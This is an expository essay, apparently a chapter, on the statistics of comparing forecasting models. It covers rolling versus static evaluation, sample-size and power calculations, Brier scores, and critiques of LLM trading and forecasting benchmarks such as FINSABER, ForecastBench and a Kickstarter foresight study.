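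With 250 trading days, a single split might use 200 for training and 50 for testing. A rolling evaluation could train on the first 130 days, test on the next 20, add those 20 to the training data, and continue until it has tested on 120 days. For a forecaster with a true accuracy of 55% and independent errors, this lowers the standard error of the measured accuracy from 7.0 to 4.5 percentage points. But the first model has only 130 days to learn from, so the evaluation may underestimate a network that needs more data.

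The result is for a network that is retrained regularly, which may perform differently from one trained once. The six 20-day blocks don't overlap, but they are not independent experiments, because later models train on most of the data that earlier ones used, and a difficult period can extend over several blocks. Computing a single AUC from scores pooled across origins can also mislead, since each retraining may shift the general level of the scores.

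### One static split or monthly retraining

In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) measured how much the choice between a single split and rolling origins affects a ranking. They forecast daily levels of PM10, a form of particulate air pollution, at 425 European monitoring stations and, separately, at 365 in the United States. Their three main models were the naïve forecast, a classical time-series model (SARIMA) and a method based on decision trees (XGBoost), none of which is a neural network.

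In the static version, each model was trained once, on the first 75% of the data before the test period. In the rolling version, each model was retrained every month. Both versions were scored on forecasts for one to seven days ahead, made at the start of each month over the last two years. That gives about 24 forecasts per station and horizon, on the same dates in both versions.

Monahan and da Silva also made small changes within each version to see how much the ranking changes when the evaluation method stays the same. The table shows the European results, with their ranking measure converted into the average number of model pairs, out of three, that changed order. Two unrelated random rankings would differ on 1.5 pairs on average. A change of winner means a different model came first on at least four of the seven horizons.

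| Change | Pairs in a different order | Stations with a new winner |
|---|---|---|
| Static split replaced by monthly retraining | 1.2 | 35.3% |
| Retraining dates moved by 15 days | 0.35 | 4.9% |
| End of static training moved by 1 or 3 months | 0.11 | 0.8% |

The first percentage has a wide 95% interval, 22% to 48%, because nearby stations behave alike. The corresponding percentage in the United States was 31.5%. With nine models instead of three, the winner changed at 60.2% of European stations. Combining the rankings from up to 15 slightly different runs of one version hardly reduced its disagreement with the other version.

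Monahan and da Silva at first mistakenly moved the scored dates along with the retraining dates, and an average of 1.1 pairs changed order instead of 0.35. In a similar comparison with nine models, the winner changed at 85.9% of stations when almost none of the scored dates matched, and at 22.8% when all of them did. They treat the change in scored dates as a flaw in the control and correct it, which is right for their question. But the mistake is also relevant to small tests, because replacing about 24 scored dates disturbed the ranking nearly as much as changing the whole method of evaluation.

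The two versions also differed in how clearly they separated the models. The Model Confidence Set (the models that a test cannot rule out as the best) contained all three models for 65.3% of station-horizon combinations under monthly retraining, but for only 9.1% under the static split.

The static split didn't include more forecasts, so a larger test can't explain the difference. The static split may be better at distinguishing the models it tests. A model trained once keeps the same faults for all 24 forecasts, which could produce steady differences between models, whereas monthly retraining may bring the models closer together. In that case the static result would be correct, but only for models used without retraining.

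The confidence set would be overconfident as a verdict on the three methods, because it treats the trained models as fixed. It allows for chance in the scored dates but not in the training data, an omission that Nadeau and Bengio criticise. Moving the end of training by up to three months hardly changed the static ranking, but this is weak evidence that the error from training data is small. Three months are only about 5% of the training data at a typical station, so the models were unlikely to change much.

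The rolling results rarely contradict the static winner outright, which fell outside the rolling confidence set on most horizons at only one European station. More often, the rolling evaluation did not clearly separate the models, and its nominally best model differed from the static winner at about a third of stations. The static split's clear result is therefore not a reliable guide for someone who plans to retrain every month. For models trained once, a further two years of data could show whether that result was justified. It would be if the models that the static split excluded did worse again.

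The static models had also stopped training a median of 637 days before the test period began. To check whether old training data caused the changes in ranking, Monahan and da Silva extended training up to the test period. The disagreement with the rolling version fell only from 1.20 to 1.16 pairs. The study covers one pollutant and no neural networks, so its percentages may not apply to other forecasts.

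### Ten windows of 43 days

*From Knowing to Doing*, the benchmark for language models that trade shares, combines several seeds with several test windows. It ranks ten models mainly on the 548-day window, with several seeds per model. It also uses ten short windows, in which the Chinese CSI 300 share index returned between −6.5% and +24.3%. It tests one model on all ten short windows with five seeds and various settings, and three others on the same windows with three seeds.

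Results depended on the seed even over 548 days. GPT-5.5 ranked second by median return across seeds, but fifth by the average return in the benchmark's breakdown of where the profits came from. The other nine models stayed in the same order relative to each other on both measures. At least one of GPT-5.5's runs probably did much worse than the rest, despite using the same days and data.

The results for three leading models are very different on the short windows. The figures below are medians from tests that hid the share names and dates.

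| Model | Return over 548 days | Return per short window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −1.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | −1.4% |

The index itself gained 36.9% over the long window but almost nothing in the median short one. Much of its rise came in bursts, including gains of 24.3% and 12.1% in two of the short windows, and such extremes have little effect on a median. The ranking also changes, with Doubao slightly ahead of Claude over the long window but clearly behind it in the typical short one.

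Testing on ten windows shows how much the results depend on market conditions, which more seeds could not show. But ten is a small sample, and it is not a random one, because the benchmark's designers chose the windows to cover different conditions. Some windows also overlap. Half of the trading days in the fifth window (21 October to 13 December 2024) are also in the fourth.

Even if the ten windows were independent, one model would have to beat another in at least nine of them for a significant result, because an eight-to-two split has a p-value of 0.11. The five runs in each window, one per seed, are all tested on the same market data, so counting them separately would give 50 comparisons but not 50 independent ones.

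## What longer windows and more cases add

Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many cases it needs. That number depends on the smallest lead worth detecting, the share of discordant cases (those that only one of the two models gets right) and the power, which is the chance that the test will detect a lead of that size if one exists. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%.

### How many days a lead requires

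Let δ be the true difference in accuracy between two models and ψ the share of discordant cases. If the models were equally good, the measured lead over n independent cases would have a standard error of √(ψ/n), so a lead is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(ψ/n). If the true lead is δ, the measured leads scatter around δ with a slightly smaller standard error, √((ψ − δ²)/n). For 80% of them to exceed the limit, δ has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors above it. Solving for n gives

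n = ( 1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²) )² / δ².

When 30% of cases are discordant, detecting a lead of 5 percentage points requires about 940 cases, or nearly four years of daily forecasts. Detecting a lead of 2 points requires about 5,900, or more than 23 years.

| True lead | Cases needed, 10% discordant | 30% discordant | 50% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 230 | 390 |
| 5 points | 310 | 940 | 1,570 |
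| 3 points | 870 | 2,610 | 4,360 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 5,900 | 9,800 |

The median test window in Zhang's audit of trading papers is 12 months. If the model makes one forecast a day and 30% of cases are discordant, a test of that length has 80% power to detect a lead of about 10 points. Under the same assumptions, a 30-day test has 80% power only if the lead is about 27 points.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If wins and losses on successive days had a correlation of 0.3, the test would need about 1,750 trading days, or seven years, instead of 940. Adding stocks shortens the test only up to a point. If their wins and losses on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, the test takes 315 days with 20 stocks and 283 with 500.

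### How many events an AUC requires

The precision of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the rarer class, so medical researchers count events (patients who turn out to have the outcome). An old rule of thumb for testing a prediction model on new patients is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2016) kept the minimum of 100 events but advised 200 or more.

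Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) objected to fixed minimum sample sizes in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome*. Even 200 events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. They recommend choosing a target width for the confidence interval and calculating how many cases are needed to achieve it.

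The Hanley-McNeil formula gives an AUC of 0.70 a 95% margin of ±0.07 with 100 cases in each class and ±0.05 with about 200 in each. A forecaster of up and down days needs about 20 months of data to reach ±0.05. If the event happens on only one day in ten, the same margin requires about 140 events, which take more than five and a half years to occur.

Comparing two forecasters takes longer than measuring one. Suppose their true AUCs are 0.75 and 0.70 and the measured AUCs have a correlation of 0.42, as in an earlier example. An 80% chance of finding a significant difference then requires about 460 positives and 460 negatives, almost the same total as for detecting a 5-point lead in accuracy.

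### From six months to two decades

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025; conference proceedings 2026) re-tests trading systems on much longer windows than their developers used. It lists nine earlier systems in which a language model helps choose or trade stocks. Seven have a stated test window, from three months (TradingAgents, on three stocks) to two years (MarketSenseAI 2.0, on 100). Four of these windows are eight months or shorter, and those tests cover only three to eight stocks each.

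The researchers built a testing framework called FINSABER and first repeated an earlier test on four stocks, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. They ran two systems with public code, FinMem and FinAgent, each with two OpenAI models. The table compares FinMem's Sharpe ratios with those from buying and holding the stock.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, published | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem with GPT-4o |
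|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −0.34 | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Netflix | 1.33 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
| Microsoft | 0.97 | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

In its published results, FinMem beat buy and hold on all four stocks. In the new runs, it did so on three with GPT-4o-mini and only one with GPT-4o. Much of the advantage therefore disappeared on the same stocks and days, before the researchers lengthened the test. FinAgent beat buy and hold on Tesla and Amazon with either model, but older statistical methods had the best ratios on Amazon and Microsoft.

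Half a year is far too short to measure a Sharpe ratio. The average daily return over n days has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily returns. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so the annualized ratio has a standard error of about 1/√T, where T is the number of years. The 95% margin is about ±2.8 for this window, which is larger than any ratio in the table, and ±0.44 for 20 years.

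The researchers then tested the same four stocks from 2004, or the earliest available date, to the start of 2024, using two-year windows that moved forward one year at a time. The language models still had the highest annual returns only on Tesla, where FinAgent returned 60% and FinMem 42%, against 38% for buy and hold. Neither lead was close to significant (p = 0.80 and 0.94). On Netflix, buy and hold returned 24% a year, FinAgent 17% and FinMem 13%. On Amazon and Microsoft, buy and hold did significantly better than FinMem but not significantly better than FinAgent.

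The broadest test used simple rules to pick new stocks each year from the S&P 500, including companies that were later delisted. Depending on the rule, the test covered 63 to 91 different stocks. With five random stocks a year, buy and hold had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. With stocks that had recently risen the most, FinAgent had a higher annual return than buy and hold (14% against 10%) but a lower Sharpe ratio (0.10 against 0.38), because its returns varied widely between stocks and years.

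Buy and hold beat both systems in paired t-tests, with p-values from 0.012 down to 0.000003. The smallest are probably too small, because a t-test assumes independent pairs and stocks in the same year share the market's moves. Even so, the systems' reported advantages had clearly disappeared.

The paper also concludes that the systems lack genuine skill, because neither had a significant alpha (the part of the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain). The evidence for this is weaker. On the stocks with strong recent gains, FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% with a p-value of 0.35, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −7% to 20%, so even two decades of data were not enough to distinguish a very valuable skill from none.

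### What two more months changed

The researchers also compare FinMem's published results with results for a window that ends two months later, on 10 June 2023. The return on Microsoft changes from a 23% gain to a 22% loss, and the return on Netflix from a 36% gain to a 10% loss. They present this as evidence that slightly extending a short test can reverse its result.

However, the figures for the longer window come from another paper, so the two results are from separate runs, not one run extended by two months. A single run would have had to lose 37% in those two months, while Microsoft shares rose, to go from a 23% gain to a 22% loss. Differences between the runs probably explain most of the change.

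The fixed trading rules give a cleaner comparison, because the researchers ran them on both windows themselves and a fixed rule makes the same trades every time it runs on the same data. The longer window adds two months and also starts a day earlier. Buying and holding Tesla lost 20% over the first window and gained 2% over the longer one. On Amazon, the best of six rules over the first window was ATR Band, which trades when the price leaves its usual range. It gained 11%. Over the longer window, a rule that compares the average prices of the last 10 and 20 days overtook it, going from a loss of 4% to a gain of 14%.

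### What a longer window leaves biased

Sampling error shrinks as the window grows, but the bias from a poor choice of stocks stays the same. Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are famous partly because their shares rose so much. In the FINSABER tests, buying and holding them returned 22% a year on average, compared with 7% for random members of the S&P 500. A longer test on those four stocks would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated return.

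Leaving out companies that failed has a similar effect, known as survivorship bias. If a researcher tests a strategy on the history of companies on today's list of large companies, the test includes only those that did well enough to be on it. FINSABER avoids this by using the list as it stood at the start of each period.

A comparison with buy and hold on the same stocks removes some of this bias, since both strategies benefit from the rise. The comparison doesn't help if someone chose the stocks or dates because the new system did well on them. Tesla may be an example. FinMem's best published result was on Tesla, which was also the only one of the four stocks on which the language models still led over the longer period.

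### Why waiting four years is rarely an option

One objection to long windows is that markets change. A strategy that worked in 2005 may have stopped working once other traders copied it, so an average over two decades may not describe any particular year. The FINSABER paper mentions pairs trading, a bet that two stocks that usually move together will do so again after drifting apart. One study tested it on 40 years of data, and a later one extended the data to 48 years and found that the profits had declined.

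Splitting the long window into periods addresses this objection but makes the sample small again. The researchers sorted calendar years by the return of the S&P 500 and called a fall of at least 20% a bear market. FinMem's average Sharpe ratio in bear markets was −0.97, against −0.28 for buy and hold, and they concluded that language models take too much risk in a downturn. But 2008 was the only year in the period with a fall that large (the fall in 2022 was just under 20%), so the bear-market results come from a single crash, however many stocks and days the test includes.

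A second objection is that models change. Researchers retrain many neural forecasters regularly, and developers replace language models within months, so a language model with four years of live results would hardly interest anyone choosing one today.

A clean test of a language model also has to start after its training cutoff, and GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of the period that FINSABER tests. The researchers reply that this knowledge would have helped the language models, which lost anyway. That is a good defence of a negative result, but it wouldn't work if the models had won.

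Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *ForecastBench* that published training cutoffs are often estimates, and that later tuning can add newer information. A fixed set of past questions also goes out of date, because newer models have later cutoffs and may have been trained on the answers.

### Getting more out of each forecast

A researcher who can't get more days of data can use more of the information in each forecast. Accuracy counts a stated probability of 51% the same as one of 95%. The Brier score instead uses the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always states 50% scores 0.25.

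Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of a rise and another gives 55%. If the market rises, both are correct, but their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.20. If it falls, both are wrong, and the bolder forecaster pays more, with 0.64 against 0.30. Which of them does better in the long run depends on how often the market rises on such days. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states f, the expected score is

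q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = q × (1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term on the right is the unavoidable uncertainty of the event, and the second is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. The penalty is zero only when f equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its best estimate of the probability. If the true chance is 80%, the bolder forecaster has an expected score of 0.16 and the other has 0.22. Accuracy can't detect this difference, however many days are tested.

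The gain from using Brier scores is smaller when the forecasters also differ in accuracy. Suppose the true chance of a rise varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and the better forecaster always outputs it exactly. The other forecaster uses only part of the information that determines the chance, and its probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the two accuracies are 59% and 54%, and the forecasters disagree about the direction on 35% of days. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,140 days using accuracy and about 700 using Brier scores. The Brier score needs fewer days because it gives more weight to large disagreements, which are more informative than a disagreement between 51% and 49%.

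Both numbers are still in the hundreds. On a 30-day test, the worse forecaster would have the better Brier score 28% of the time and the better accuracy about 32% of the time.

Accuracy can be a more sensitive measure than the Brier score. Showing that the better forecaster in this example has any skill takes about 240 days if a researcher compares its accuracy with a coin's 50%, but about 550 days if they compare its Brier score with the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The constant forecast is a harder baseline because it avoids the penalty for misplaced confidence. A forecaster that is right 55% of the time but always assigns 90% probability to its chosen direction scores 0.37, much worse than 0.25, even though its choice of direction is useful.

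### A thousand questions on one date

The other way to avoid a long wait is to ask many questions at once. ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, all about events whose outcome nobody knows yet, so no model can have had access to the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a given date, come from templates filled with regularly updated data. The first outcomes are known after a week.

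In the first round, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues also put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, with a 95% interval of 0.076 to 0.116. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, with an interval of 0.099 to 0.146. The intervals overlap, but the p-value for the difference was below 0.001.

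That p-value comes from a paired bootstrap, which scores both forecasters on the same resampled questions each time and records the difference. Karger and colleagues explain the advantage of pairing with an extreme case in which one model beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. Each model's score may vary widely from sample to sample, but the difference never changes, so the better model wins in every sample.

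The published intervals show how much the pairing mattered. If the two scores had been independent, the difference of 0.026 would have been about 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.10. A p-value below 0.001 requires a correlation of at least about 0.76 between the scores. A correlation that high is plausible because a surprising event worsens the scores of nearly everyone who forecast it.

For the language models alone, the full set of 1,000 questions gave intervals about a quarter as wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.123, GPT-4 Turbo 0.126 and GPT-4o 0.128. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score differed significantly from GPT-4o's (p < 0.01) but not from GPT-4 Turbo's (p = 0.096).

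These p-values assume that the questions are independent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the p-values may overstate the certainty if many events are related, but they find the variety of topics and sources somewhat reassuring. That variety is less reassuring for the full set, because half of the 1,000 questions combine two others in the set, such as whether both events will happen. Most template questions also count several times, with forecasts for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead. The 6,389 scored forecasts in the comparison of language models therefore come from only 500 basic questions, all asked on the same date. A single event could affect many of them, as in the earlier example of questions that all depend on one election.

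Half of the overall score in the human comparison comes from just 76 forecasts on market questions. When a market question had no outcome yet, the benchmark scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast. This makes results available sooner but partly rewards agreement with the crowd, and the best language models were given an earlier crowd forecast in their instructions. The superforecasters' lead is large enough that I would not expect these problems to reverse it, but the order of models whose scores are a few thousandths apart is much less secure.

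Adding questions from more domains also broadens what a test measures. The average score over elections, temperatures and chess ratings measures general forecasting ability, and the model with the best average may not be the best at forecasting tomorrow's exchange rate.

### Thirty ventures and 147 training runs

Researchers can't easily add days or questions to some tests. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 19 language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. They collected all the forecasts while the projects were still raising funds, so no model could have known the results. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Three investors with business-school training ranked the same projects from the same summaries.

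Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. The difference of 0.29 had a p-value of 0.063. Csaszar and colleagues call this significant at the 90% level and conclude that the top models outperform the human benchmarks, but it is not significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.60, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to very large. If it is 0.29, a new test would need about 70 projects for 80% power.

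The 870 comparisons don't help because they all involve the same 30 projects, just as the pairs behind an AUC share their cases. Csaszar and colleagues correctly resample whole projects, and they acknowledge that 30 are too few to distinguish similar models. Gemini's lead of 0.03 over GPT-5 had a p-value of 0.69. When they repeated the test on 26 new projects, the models' performance rankings in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.54. The repeat included no human forecasters, so it doesn't settle whether the best model beats the best investor. The evidence that the best model beats the combined ranking of 346 managers is much stronger, with a gap of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.001.

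The money raised is an even less stable measure than the ranking. One project received $482,000, or 36% of the total for all 30. Csaszar and colleagues divided the amount raised by each forecaster's five favourites by the amount raised by the five most successful projects. The result was above 83% for twelve forecasters and below 50% for all the others. Nobody who left out the largest project could have reached 83%, so the split probably depends largely on that project.

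*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about five times as many cases, but the difference it measured was much smaller. It gave forecasters the first 20% of the curve from real neural network training runs and asked them to predict the rest. Its skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On 147 runs from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.03 higher than the curve-fitting program LC-PFN, with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.11.

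This difference is not significant either, but the result is more informative than the one for the ventures because the interval is narrow enough to show that the two methods are close and that Claude is at most slightly worse. If the true difference is 0.03, finding out which method is better would take about 1,600 runs.

Another comparison in the study gave a clear result with almost the same number of cases. On 148 runs from fine-tuning, a later stage of training, GPT-5.6 Sol led LC-PFN by 0.10, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.16. Zhao and colleagues resampled related runs together, which accounts for one kind of dependence. They did not adjust the intervals for the dozens of comparisons in the study, so a few that just exclude zero may do so by chance.
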